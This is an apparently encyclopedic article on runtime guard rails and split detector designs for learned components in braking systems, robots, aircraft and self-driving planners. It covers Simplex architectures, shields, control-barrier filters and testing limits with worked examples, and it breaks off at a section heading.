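# Deterministic Guard Rails and Single-Metric Model Ensembles: Limiting How Learned Components Fail

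## What it means to wrap or split a learned component

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images or a language model that chooses which software tool to call. Such components do work that nobody knows how to program by hand, but they go wrong in ways that their makers cannot list in advance. Engineers call each distinct way of going wrong a failure mode. They can try to limit the damage by wrapping or splitting the component. Wrapping adds a guard rail, a module of written rules that can block, correct or replace the component's output. Splitting divides the job among several single-metric models, each of which keeps one kind of error low at the expense of others, and combines their answers.

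### An emergency brake and its two failure modes

Automatic emergency braking shows both designs at a small scale. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that they built and tested entirely in a driving simulator. It works on a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian in view. When the radar detects an object ahead, a fixed formula gives the time to collision if the car and object keep their speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the learned component, a pedestrian detector, which draws a box around anything it classifies as a person and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold and some further checks then agree, the car brakes at full power.

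Two kinds of detector failure matter here. A miss, or false negative, leaves a real pedestrian unreported. A false alarm, or false positive, reports a pedestrian where there is none, and the car may then brake for a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues treated both as dangerous. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one the driver can still control by braking. Braking for a false alarm, or ghost braking, can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

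Automatic braking systems also have trouble on real roads. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that a United States standard of May 2024 requires new light vehicles to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and to brake for them at up to 45 mph. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from 2029 to 2031, citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Truck drivers also report false alarms. Land Line's *NHTSA* mentions brakes that engaged for the shadow of an overpass. It also mentions a federal investigation, open since May 2023, into 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, some of which came to a full stop in a travel lane. Neither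 account separates the faults of a learned detector from those of the radar or the brakes.

### Why one accuracy figure hides both

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model gets right, and it depends heavily on how common each kind of case is. Suppose a car's radar raises 100,000 alerts, 100 of which are for pedestrians. A detector that misclassifies 1% of the pedestrians and 1% of everything else finds 99 pedestrians, raises 999 false alarms, and has an accuracy of 99.0%. A detector that never reports a pedestrian has a higher accuracy, 99.9%, because it is wrong only on the 100 pedestrian alerts.

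By contrast, about 97% of the 208,884 images in SMIRK's final test set (the verification data) contain a pedestrian. A program that always reported a pedestrian would be right about as often, but it would brake for every object in its path.

Four measures keep the two errors apart:

- The miss rate is the share of real pedestrians that the detector fails to report.
- Recall is the share that it does report, so recall and miss rate add up to one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) contains a requirement of this kind, a miss rate of at most 0.1 in test, which is the same demand as a recall of at least 0.9.
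- The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a pedestrian in which the detector reports one.
- Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are right. In the example of the 100,000 alerts it is 99 out of 1,098, or 9%.

A false-alarm rate is slightly harder to define for object detectors, because the places in an image where there is no pedestrian can't be counted. Borg and colleagues therefore counted false positives per image. They allowed at most 0.1% within 80 metres, and a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. They also counted a detection as false if its box overlapped the true outline too poorly, so some of their false positives are badly drawn boxes around real children, for whom braking would have been the right response.

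Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. Borg and colleagues set theirs at 0.448, which kept false positives under the 0.1% limit on the development data with some margin. The same threshold gave 0.21% on the verification data, about twice the limit, so a threshold can exceed its limit when later data differ from the data used to set it.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

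Relying on testing alone, without either design, would require many trials of the detector. If a component fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this probability drops below 5% only when *n* reaches ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which is about 2,995. So a tester needs roughly 3,000 trials without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

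The shortcut for the number of trials is 3/*p*, the "rule of three", which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, and 1 in a million takes about three million. These are minimums because any failure raises the number of trials needed, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) stresses in its own derivation for a learned detector. With one failure, a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,700 trials.

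The calculation also assumes a constant failure probability and independent trials, the model that *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) sets out for components that act on demand. Video frames a tenth of a second apart are far from independent. SMIRK's 208,884 verification images come from 1,888 scripted scenarios, of which 1,848 show one of three pedestrian figures and 40 show a cube or a pyramid. Counting each scenario as one independent trial is generous, given how few figures there are. Even with that count, a test with no errors would support a miss rate below about 0.16% but a false-alarm rate only below about 7%.

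Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that nobody can fully describe how often each situation occurs in a setting as complex as traffic, so any failure rate measured in trials only approximates the rate in operation. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that training minimises the average error, while harm tends to come from conditions that are rare or absent in the data, where the model's behaviour depends on guesses built into its form. Deliberately searching for failures helps to find them but does not measure how often they occur. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes this point about collision warnings in aircraft, where a single bad case proves that failure is possible but does not show whether the rate is acceptable.

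Testing is still useful. Kaur argues, about tests of AI models for harmful output, that a clean record is strong evidence against frequent failures, and the same holds for a detector. But if a job requires a failure rate of 1 in a million and tests can only establish a rate of 1 in 1,000, something other than more trials of the same component has to make up the difference.

### The wrapper

In a wrapped brake, the detector takes the camera image and passes its boxes and scores to the guard rail, which also receives any other data its rules need, such as the radar track and the car's speed. The output is a command to brake or not to brake. The guard rail can override the detector, but not the other way round. When it rejects the detector's output, a simpler behaviour or controller, called the fallback, takes over. SMIRK's fallback is to leave the braking to the driver, so a driverless car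 could not use it. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a similar device in classification, the "reject option", where a model gives no answer and a person takes over. They note that when the response must come within milliseconds, only something like an automatic stop will work.

SMIRK's guard rail is a small rule engine with checks such as that pedestrians do not fly. Borg and colleagues place it inside what they call a safety cage, but the main part of that cage is itself a learned component: an anomaly detector, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The network rebuilds familiar images well and strange ones badly, and a rebuilding error above a fixed limit leads the cage to reject the image. This filter had a large effect on the verification images within 50 metres. (The precision and recall below follow from the published counts. One table in the paper gives 2,972 for the last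 miss count, but the other figures fit 2,927.)

| | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 178 | 165 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Detector and anomaly filter | 21 | 2,927 | 99.98% | 96.6% |

The filter removed most of the false positives but increased the misses almost eighteenfold, though the total stayed within the 7% limit. Checks in the cage can only reject detections, so they can remove false positives and add misses, but they cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 involved one figure, a male construction worker, and the development data contained no such figure. The filter is meant to reject whatever does not look like the training data, so it can also reject pedestrians who look unfamiliar.

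A guard rail against misses would need a different layout. It might read the radar directly and brake for any solid object less than one second away, whatever the detector's score. That rule would save some people the detector misses, but it would also stop the car for harmless objects such as an empty carton.

Either kind of guard rail has to act while the car is still in the safe set, the states from which it can still avoid harm. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible frame in all 25 of its scripted pedestrian scenarios, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of the two, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car moving at 16 metres per second. The detection and the braking command were both correct, but the car had already left the safe set, so braking could not prevent the collision.

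### The split

In a split brake, two detectors receive the same image. The first has a low threshold, or training that penalises misses heavily, so it reports almost every pedestrian but also many cones. The second is designed to avoid false alarms and reports only what it scores very highly. Each outputs a yes or a no, and a short written rule determines the car's action from the two outputs. The car brakes hard only if both are yes. If only the first is yes, the car might sound a warning and brake gently. If both are no, the car does nothing.

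Two thresholds on the same model would give only the graded response, because every image that clears the higher threshold also clears the lower one. To catch errors that a single model cannot, the detectors must fail on different images. The combined error rates depend on the combination rule and on how much the errors overlap, as the sections on combining models and on shared failures explain.

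SE-ML's practice guide *Separate Deterministic and Probabilistic Concerns* recommends keeping thresholds and rules for combining outputs outside the model, in ordinary code with explicit parameters. Engineers can then test the rules without the network and change them without retraining. The guide also recommends against using learning for any task that a known procedure solves exactly. Calculating time to collision in SMIRK is one such task, since a formula gives the answer.

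### A deterministic rule can still be wrong

A module is deterministic if the same input and stored state always produce the same output. A trained network with frozen weights can also be deterministic. A guard rail differs from such a network in that people wrote its rules and can read them and compare them with a specification, the written statement of what counts as acceptable behaviour.

Much of the remaining risk lies in the specification. Burton holds that engineers cannot list every correct output except in trivial uses of machine learning, and must settle for conditions: if the input meets certain assumptions, the output must meet certain guarantees. Even "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian the system must detect, and how many wrong frames in a row are tolerable. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for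 Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specified system is the one people need. A guard rail mathematically proven to meet its specification can therefore still fail validation.

Once SMIRK's cage has rejected an object as an anomaly, the object stays rejected, whatever later frames contain. Borg and colleagues justify this rule on the grounds that only one object ever appears in their scenarios. The rule is deterministic, simple and easy to verify, but one mistaken rejection of a real pedestrian always rules out braking for the rest of the encounter. The time-to-collision formula also has a weakness, because it assumes constant motion and so gives no warning of a person standing at the kerb who is about to step out.

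### Older relatives

Both designs predate machine learning. The centrifugal governor that James Watt adapted to the steam engine in 1788 had weights that swung outward as the engine sped up, which reduced the flow of steam. A boiler's safety valve is closer to a guard rail, because it opens only when the pressure passes a limit. Varshney and Alemzadeh class such valves, along with electrical fuses and the dead man's switches on trains, as systems that remain safe when they fail.

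Splitting a learned component comes from the older practice of using redundant channels. Aircraft and nuclear plants measure the same quantity through several sensors and computers and act on the majority, and Borg and colleagues list voting, override and diverse redundancy among the safety patterns established for systems without AI. Unlike classical channels, which all do the same job to the same standard, single-metric models are designed to make different errors.

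In the 1990s, software engineers added the idea of pairing a complex controller that they could not fully verify with a simple one that they could, and switching to the simple one when the complex one goes wrong. The Simplex architecture is the best-known example. Luckcuck recommends a similar approach for learned components, using them only for functions that suit them and designing the rest of the system so that their failures do not spread.

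## Switching to a backup controller or correcting an unsafe command

The Simplex architecture switches from a complex controller to a simpler, verified one when necessary. A controller is a program that reads the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and issues a command, such as an acceleration. Lui Sha described the architecture in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which Crenshaw (2008) summarises in a doctoral dissertation. Other guard rails keep using the learned controller and correct only its unsafe commands. Both approaches depend on knowing the safe set and can fail when engineers get it wrong.

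### One cycle of Simplex

Simplex has three modules. The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it, and it may be a neural network. The baseline controller is the fallback, and it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine out of harm from a known set of states. The decision module chooses between the two. One control cycle, often a fraction of a second long, runs as follows:

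1. The advanced controller reads the state and proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that this command would lead to by the next cycle.
3. If the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe from the predicted state, the command goes through. If not, the baseline controller takes over at once. This test is the switching condition.
4. While the baseline controller is in charge, the decision module checks a stricter return condition in every cycle, and hands control back when the machine meets it.

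Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, work out both conditions for a simulated rover that steers between obstacles. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and can brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needs *v*²/(2 × 1.6) metres to stop from a speed of *v*, or 0.2 m at top speed. The baseline controller must stop it at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, and another 0.01 m allows for objects that stick out between its distance sensors' lines of sight. At top speed, the decision module therefore switches to the baseline controller if the proposed command would leave the nearest obstacle less than 0.41 m away. The baseline controller then brakes to a halt, picks a clear heading at random and drives that way.

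Control returns to the neural network when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance traveled in five time steps at top speed. Without it, control could switch back and forth between the two controllers at the boundary. The original Simplex design had no automatic return, so the advanced controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it.

### Why switching in time keeps the machine safe

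In simulation, a car using SMIRK hit a running pedestrian despite a correct braking command, because the car had already left the safe set. The decision module therefore has to switch to the backup controller while the machine is still inside that set.

Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows state *s* when the machine receives command *a*, and let β(*s*) be the baseline controller's command in state *s*. Engineers look for the largest set *R* that contains no harmful state and for which *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) is in *R* whenever *s* is in *R*. This is the safe set for that baseline controller. Suppose the machine starts in *R*. In each cycle, either the advanced controller's command leads to a state in *R*, or the baseline controller acts and, by the definition of *R*, keeps the machine in *R*. The machine therefore never leaves *R* and never reaches a harmful state.

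This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the advanced controller. The machine would still be safe if that controller issued random commands. Engineers can therefore change the advanced controller without repeating the safety proof, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). This is useful because each round of training changes the controller. But the argument does assume that *f* describes the real machine, that the sensors report *s* correctly, that the baseline controller and the brakes work as designed, and that the decision module finishes within the cycle.

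### Checking the backup plan at run time

Verifying a baseline controller in advance can be very hard. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers can calculate one when the machine's dynamics and limits are linear, but have no direct method otherwise. Their Black-Box Simplex doesn't require proof in advance, so the baseline controller can be a neural network, or an optimiser that sometimes fails.

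In each cycle, the baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the advanced controller's command and ends in a state the machine can safely stay in indefinitely, such as being stopped at the roadside. The decision module simulates the sequence. If every state in it is safe, the module stores the sequence and executes its first command. Otherwise it discards the proposal and executes the next command of the sequence it stored earlier.

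The proof is by induction. Suppose the module holds a command sequence that is safe from the current state. After it executes the first command, the rest of the sequence is safe from the next state, and the module replaces the rest only with a sequence that has passed the check. So if the module starts with a safe sequence, it has one at every later step, whatever the two controllers propose.

A module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if a safe continuation always exists after its commands, the baseline controller always finds one, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Real components only approximate these conditions, so some unnecessary interventions are likely.

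In their first case study, Mehmood and colleagues simulated robots crossing a circle to reach the opposite side. They deliberately made both controllers unreliable by cutting short the optimisation that produces the controllers' commands. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten proposals, and all the robots still arrived. The closest any two robots came to each other was 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7.

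The second case study is a simulation of F-16 aircraft that all fly towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller consists of neural networks that compress the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks choose turns for one aircraft and one intruder, so using them for larger groups takes them outside their design. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet. The smallest separations were:

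| Aircraft | Neural networks without the decision module | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex kept them much closer to their direct routes.

These F-16 checks simulated each plan once, without wind or errors in the model. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a laptop that handled all 15 aircraft one after another could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. Crossing the circle takes almost two minutes, so real use would need faster code or several processors.

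To allow for uncertainty, the module has to replace the single simulation with a reachability calculation, which encloses all the states the machine might reach. For seven robots, this took about 2 milliseconds, well within their 0.3-second time step. But the robots have simple linear dynamics, and Mehmood and colleagues describe the calculation as currently intractable for large nonlinear systems such as a group of aircraft.

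### Retraining the controller while the baseline drives

If a decision module keeps overriding a bad controller, the machine stays safe but gets little work done. In Neural Simplex, Phan and colleagues use each override to train the neural network that serves as the controller. While the baseline controller runs the machine, the network continues to propose commands, which are tested in a simulator. Reinforcement learning, which trains by reward and penalty, then updates the network, with a large penalty for any command that would have taken the machine out of the safe set.

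The rover made 10,000 runs from random starting points, and the baseline controller took over in 456 of them. This gave about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its guard rail, before and after the updates, on the same 1,000 starting points:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed a command that would have left the safe set | 100 | 8 |
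| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million samples of ordinary training, probably because the updates concentrated on places where the network had gone wrong. The obstacles stayed in the same positions throughout, so the figures measure improvement on a familiar course. Eight failures in 1,000 are still a good reason to leave the guard rail on.

The other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin cannot be taken back once delivered, so the baseline controller turns the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, which made an unrecoverable error in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward. The safe set in this test excludes only low blood glucose, under 4 mmol/L. The proof therefore does not cover high glucose, which is also harmful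 and which turning the pump off does not correct.

### Letting learned outputs into the safety layer

Neural Simplex passes information from the guard rail to the learned component. Passing information the other way is riskier, because a learned error might then disable the guard rail. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) proves that the guard rail can still use some learned outputs safely.

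They start from Perception Simplex, an earlier design that guards against obstacles a car's neural network misses. Its safety layer uses a geometric algorithm to find obstacles in lidar data (distances measured by laser). The algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle whose height is at least *kx* + *b* at distance *x*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. From this, engineers can calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time. But the safety layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it may also brake for a harmless object beside the car's path.

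Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the lane boundaries detected by the neural network. The safety layer then brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

The theorem depends on an independence condition. The safety layer may use a learned function only if faults cannot spread between that function and the obstacle detector in either direction, whether directly or through other functions of the driving software. Lane detection meets this condition. If the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works, the probability that the fault reaches the car's planner is zero, as it was before the safety layer used the lane data. A preprocessing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not meet the condition, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer meant to catch the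 detector's errors.

If the lane and obstacle detectors both fail, neither design offers a guarantee, and the new link makes matters somewhat worse. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault reaches the planner directly, *f*₂ the same probability for an obstacle fault, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. Given that both detectors have failed, the probability of a fault in the planner is:

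- *f*₁ with Perception Simplex
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) with Synergistic Simplex
- *f*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₁) with no safety layer

If all three probabilities are one half, the results are 50%, 62.5% and 75%.

How often both detectors fail together therefore matters, and the independence condition does not determine this. The condition rules out direct dependence between the two functions but allows both to depend on a common source. In the tests, both outputs came from a single end-to-end driving network with the same camera and lidar inputs, so a dirty lens might corrupt both. Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors work and that lane detection is correct.

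The tests ran each design ten times per scenario in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the network made to miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unguarded car hit it every time, and both guarded versions always stopped. When it was in a neighbouring lane and the car had no need to brake, the unguarded car finished all ten runs, Perception Simplex finished one, and Synergistic Simplex finished seven. In a separate simulator, the safety layer instead reported the missed obstacle to the planner, which chose a new path, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. These are small tests with no other traffic, and the proof covers only obstacles that stand still or move away.

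### Shields

A shield replaces a learned controller's forbidden commands with permitted ones and leaves its other commands unchanged. "Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" (Alshiekh et al., 2018) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. According to Phan and colleagues, a program builds the shield from a model of the system and a specification written in temporal logic. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about order and time, such as "never enter the junction until the signal has cleared".

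To find the safe set, the program first deletes every state that breaks the specification. It then deletes any state in which no command is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form the safe set, and the shield permits only commands that keep the system inside it.

For example, a cart in a corridor moves 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and can change its speed by at most 1 between steps. The specification is that it never hits the end wall. A cart with speed 2 and no free cells ahead must move at least one cell on the next step and will crash, so the program deletes that state. A cart with two free cells ahead could move two cells without hitting the wall, but it would then be in the deleted state. The shield therefore replaces speed 2 with speed 1, which leaves the cart one free cell and enough time to stop.

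This method requires a finite number of states and commands. A machine with continuous positions and speeds must be approximated by dividing each variable into a finite number of steps, and the number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables. Six variables with 100 steps each give a trillion states.

Engineers also have to decide whether the learned component should train with the guard rail switched on. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep upright. They trained with two learning algorithms for a million time steps in each version of the test. In the filtered version, the guard rail replaced every unrecoverable command with the baseline controller's command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the penalised version, the network learned from its own bad command and a large penalty, and the baseline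 controller then ended the run safely.

Phan and colleagues then tested the networks without any guard rail from 1,000 starting states. The networks from the filtered version made an unrecoverable error in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while those from the penalised version made none in 500 steps. Replacing unsafe commands with random safe ones, rather than the baseline controller's, gave equally poor results. This is probably because a network that learns only from corrected commands gets no signal that its own were bad. The filter was the team's own reproduction of the approach, tested on a single simple task. Still, the size of the difference suggests that developers should record and penalise every override during training, or the network may come to depend on the guard rail all the time.

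### Control-barrier filters

For machines whose states vary continuously, a control-barrier filter makes a similar correction without dividing the world into cells. Engineers first choose a barrier function *B*, which is negative in every harmful state and zero or more in the states they want to stay in. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give the condition that a command *u* must then meet:

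∇*B*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + α(*B*(*x*)) ≥ 0

Here *x* is the state, *f* is the machine's motion without any command, and *g* is the effect of the command. The first term is the rate at which *B* changes. The function α increases with *B* and is zero when *B* is zero, so *B* may fall quickly when the machine is far from the boundary but cannot fall at all on the boundary. Many commands usually meet the condition, and the filter chooses the one closest to the learned controller's command.

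Suppose a robot is *d* = 5 m from a wall and must stay at least 2 m away. Let *B* = *d* − 2 and α(*B*) = 0.5*B*, with a gain of 0.5. If the robot approaches at speed *v*, then *B* falls at the rate *v*, and the condition becomes −*v* + 0.5(*d* − 2) ≥ 0. The robot may approach at no more than 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 1.5 m/s. A proposed speed of 1 m/s stays unchanged, and a proposed speed of 4 m/s is reduced to 1.5 m/s.

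If the learned controller keeps commanding 4 m/s, the limit falls to 1 m/s at a distance of 4 m and to 0.5 m/s at 3 m. After *t* seconds the robot is 3*e*^(−0.5*t*) metres from the margin, so it keeps getting closer but never reaches it. A Simplex guard rail would instead let the robot continue at 4 m/s until the last safe moment and then brake fully.

The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose it can brake at only 3 m/s², and an engineer raises the gain to 2 to make it work faster. The limit at 5 m is now 6 m/s, so the filter allows the proposed 4 m/s. The filter starts to slow the robot at 4 m, but the robot needs about 2.7 m to stop from 4 m/s, so it stops 0.7 m inside the margin. The filter's formula is correct, but the barrier function doesn't account for the robot's braking limit.

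Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, deal with such limits by borrowing the backup controller from Simplex. Their filter, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state over a fixed period. The state belongs to the safe set if the aircraft would obey every limit during the manoeuvre and finish in a condition it can maintain, such as level flight. The simulated manoeuvre uses only commands the aircraft can carry out, so the safe set accounts for the limits of the controls. As the aircraft approaches the edge of the set, Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, smoothly raising the manoeuvre's share from 0 to 1.

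The team tested Guardrails on the VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and location, and the aircraft stayed within them every time. According to Singletary and colleagues, this was the first use of a control-barrier method on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human flew the aircraft in these tests, although the team also intends Guardrails for AI pilots. If the scenarios count as independent trials, 14 successes support only a failure rate below about 19%, so the case for Guardrails depends mostly on the proof and on the accuracy of the aircraft model.

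### Where the guarantees fail

A safety proof applies to a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the model. Suppose the robot with a gain of 0.5 stands on a slope that adds 0.2 m/s towards the wall, and its learned controller still demands 4 m/s. The robot will drift past the margin and settle 1.6 m from the wall, where the filter's command to reverse at 0.2 m/s exactly cancels the slope. Engineers can add a range of possible disturbances to the model, but the set of reachable states then grows with each step of the prediction. The guard rail has to reject any plan that might be unsafe within that range, so a wider range leads to more false interventions.

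Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the robot's sensor overestimates distance by half a metre, the robot will approach to within 1.5 m of the wall instead of 2 m. An obstacle that the sensors miss completely does not affect the guard rail's decision. Perception Simplex's guarantee, for example, excludes obstacles that are too low for their distance.

Delay also reduces the margin. A robot that moves at 1.5 m/s and acts on a reading 0.2 seconds old is 0.3 m closer to the wall than the reading shows. Engineers can add this distance to the margin if they know the longest possible delay. Henzinger and colleagues caution that a fail-safe may still react too late if the machine is already close to leaving its safe set.

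A safe set can also be too small to be useful. Its size depends on the backup controller, and one that can only brake gives a smaller set than one that can also steer around an obstacle. With the smaller set, the guard rail intervenes in situations that a better backup controller could handle, and the machine spends much of its time slowing down or standing still. For a car in traffic, stopping can be dangerous, as the section on false interventions and unsafe fallbacks describes.

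Finally, the guard rail must finish its calculation in time. Mehmood and colleagues point out that the optimisation in a barrier filter may have no solution at some step, which leaves the filter without a safe command. Black-Box Simplex avoids this problem because the machine continues with its stored plan if a check is late or fails.

Time is also short when the barrier function is itself a neural network, as it often is for complex machines, because that network is another learned component that has to be checked. Henzinger and colleagues tried this for a simulated satellite approaching another satellite. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, a complete check in advance had not finished after two hours, so they built a monitor that checks only the states the satellite could reach soon. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the controller acts every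 100 milliseconds.

The result depended heavily on how far ahead the monitor looked. For a 16-layer network known to be faulty, a monitor that looked 4 seconds ahead found a violation in 5 of 323 runs. When it looked 20 seconds ahead, it found a violation in 181 of the 323. Many of these violations may never have led to harm, but a monitor that looks only a few seconds ahead leaves less time to respond to those that do.

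### The aviation standard and the F-16's automatic pull-up

Aviation has the most to gain from this approach, because its reliability targets are far beyond what testing can demonstrate. Hobbs and colleagues put the limit for the most serious failures in commercial aviation at about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. They use the term run-time assurance for guard rails that check and override a controller during operation. They see it as a near-term route to certification, because engineers need to verify only the guard rail to the highest standard, but they add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

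The standards organisation ASTM International has a standard for the method, F3269. The 2021 edition covers using run-time assurance to keep aircraft systems with complex functions within safe bounds.

The best evidence from operational use comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It is designed to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness in a hard turn. The US Air Force lost 24 lives in 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, according to DefenceTalk. The system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In Simplex terms, the pilot acts as the advanced controller and the automatic recovery as the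 baseline controller.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with AFRL, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts come from the developers, but the Air Force Safety Center also credited the system with two rescues in 2020, according to Popular Science. In both cases the pilots woke up during the pull-up and helped complete the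 recovery. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but this developer's estimate is much harder to confirm than individual rescues.

Several features of the problem favour a guard rail. The ground does not move, engineers know the aircraft's dynamics well, and a pull-up is nearly always the right response. The system acts only at the last instant, which limits false interventions. However, it relies on GPS and the terrain map, as AFRL notes, so an error in either could make it fail. A neural network might also need correction far more often than a trained pilot, who rarely flies towards the ground by mistake, so safety would depend more on the fallback.

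*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for much less predictable components. It places a Simplex layer beneath vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. The paper is a research agenda, and it lists writing adequate specifications as an open problem.

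## Rule checks on the planned path of a self-driving car

A self-driving car's planner, the software that decides how the car moves, produces a path for the next few seconds, with a position and a speed for each moment. When the planner is a learned component, a guard rail of written rules can check the whole path, not just a single command, before the car follows any of it.

### One path through the checks

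*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that learned to plan by imitating 300 hours of human driving, and a "fallback layer" of written rules that checks every path the network proposes. Engineers at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, tested the system on public roads.

The network takes the positions, sizes and types of nearby road users from a separate perception system, and the lanes and stop lines from a map. It does not read camera images. Its output is a list of evenly spaced future states, each with a position, heading, speed, acceleration and curvature.

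Suppose the network proposes to continue at 10 m/s past a bus that is pulling out. The fallback layer runs these checks:

1. Feasibility. The path must stay within limits on acceleration, curvature, and how abruptly either of them changes. The team measured these limits on a real car and usually tightened them for comfort.
2. Traffic rules. The path must not run a red light or a stop sign, take another driver's right of way, or leave the drivable surface.
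3. Collision. A prediction module estimates where every other road user will be at each moment, and the path must not overlap with any of them. It must also keep a minimum distance and a minimum time to collision.

The path past the bus is feasible and legal, but it overlaps with the bus's predicted position, so the layer rejects it. The layer then generates alternatives along the lane that hold a steady speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, or make an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on each alternative, and the car follows the passing one closest to the network's original path.

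Closeness is measured by the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two paths. This example compares only the distance traveled after one, two and three seconds, which is 10, 20 and 30 m on the network's path. Dropping back behind the bus gives 9, 17 and 24 m, a difference of √(1² + 3² + 6²) = 6.8. An emergency stop at 8 m/s² gives 6, 6.25 and 6.25 m, a difference of 27.7. If both alternatives pass the checks, the car drops back behind the bus because that path is closer to the network's.

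The rule-checking layer searches for the acceptable path closest to the planned one, not the safest path, much as a control-barrier filter picks the permitted command closest to the learned one. The car may therefore drive at the edge of what the rules allow, and its safety depends heavily on where engineers set the limits.

### How far behind is far enough

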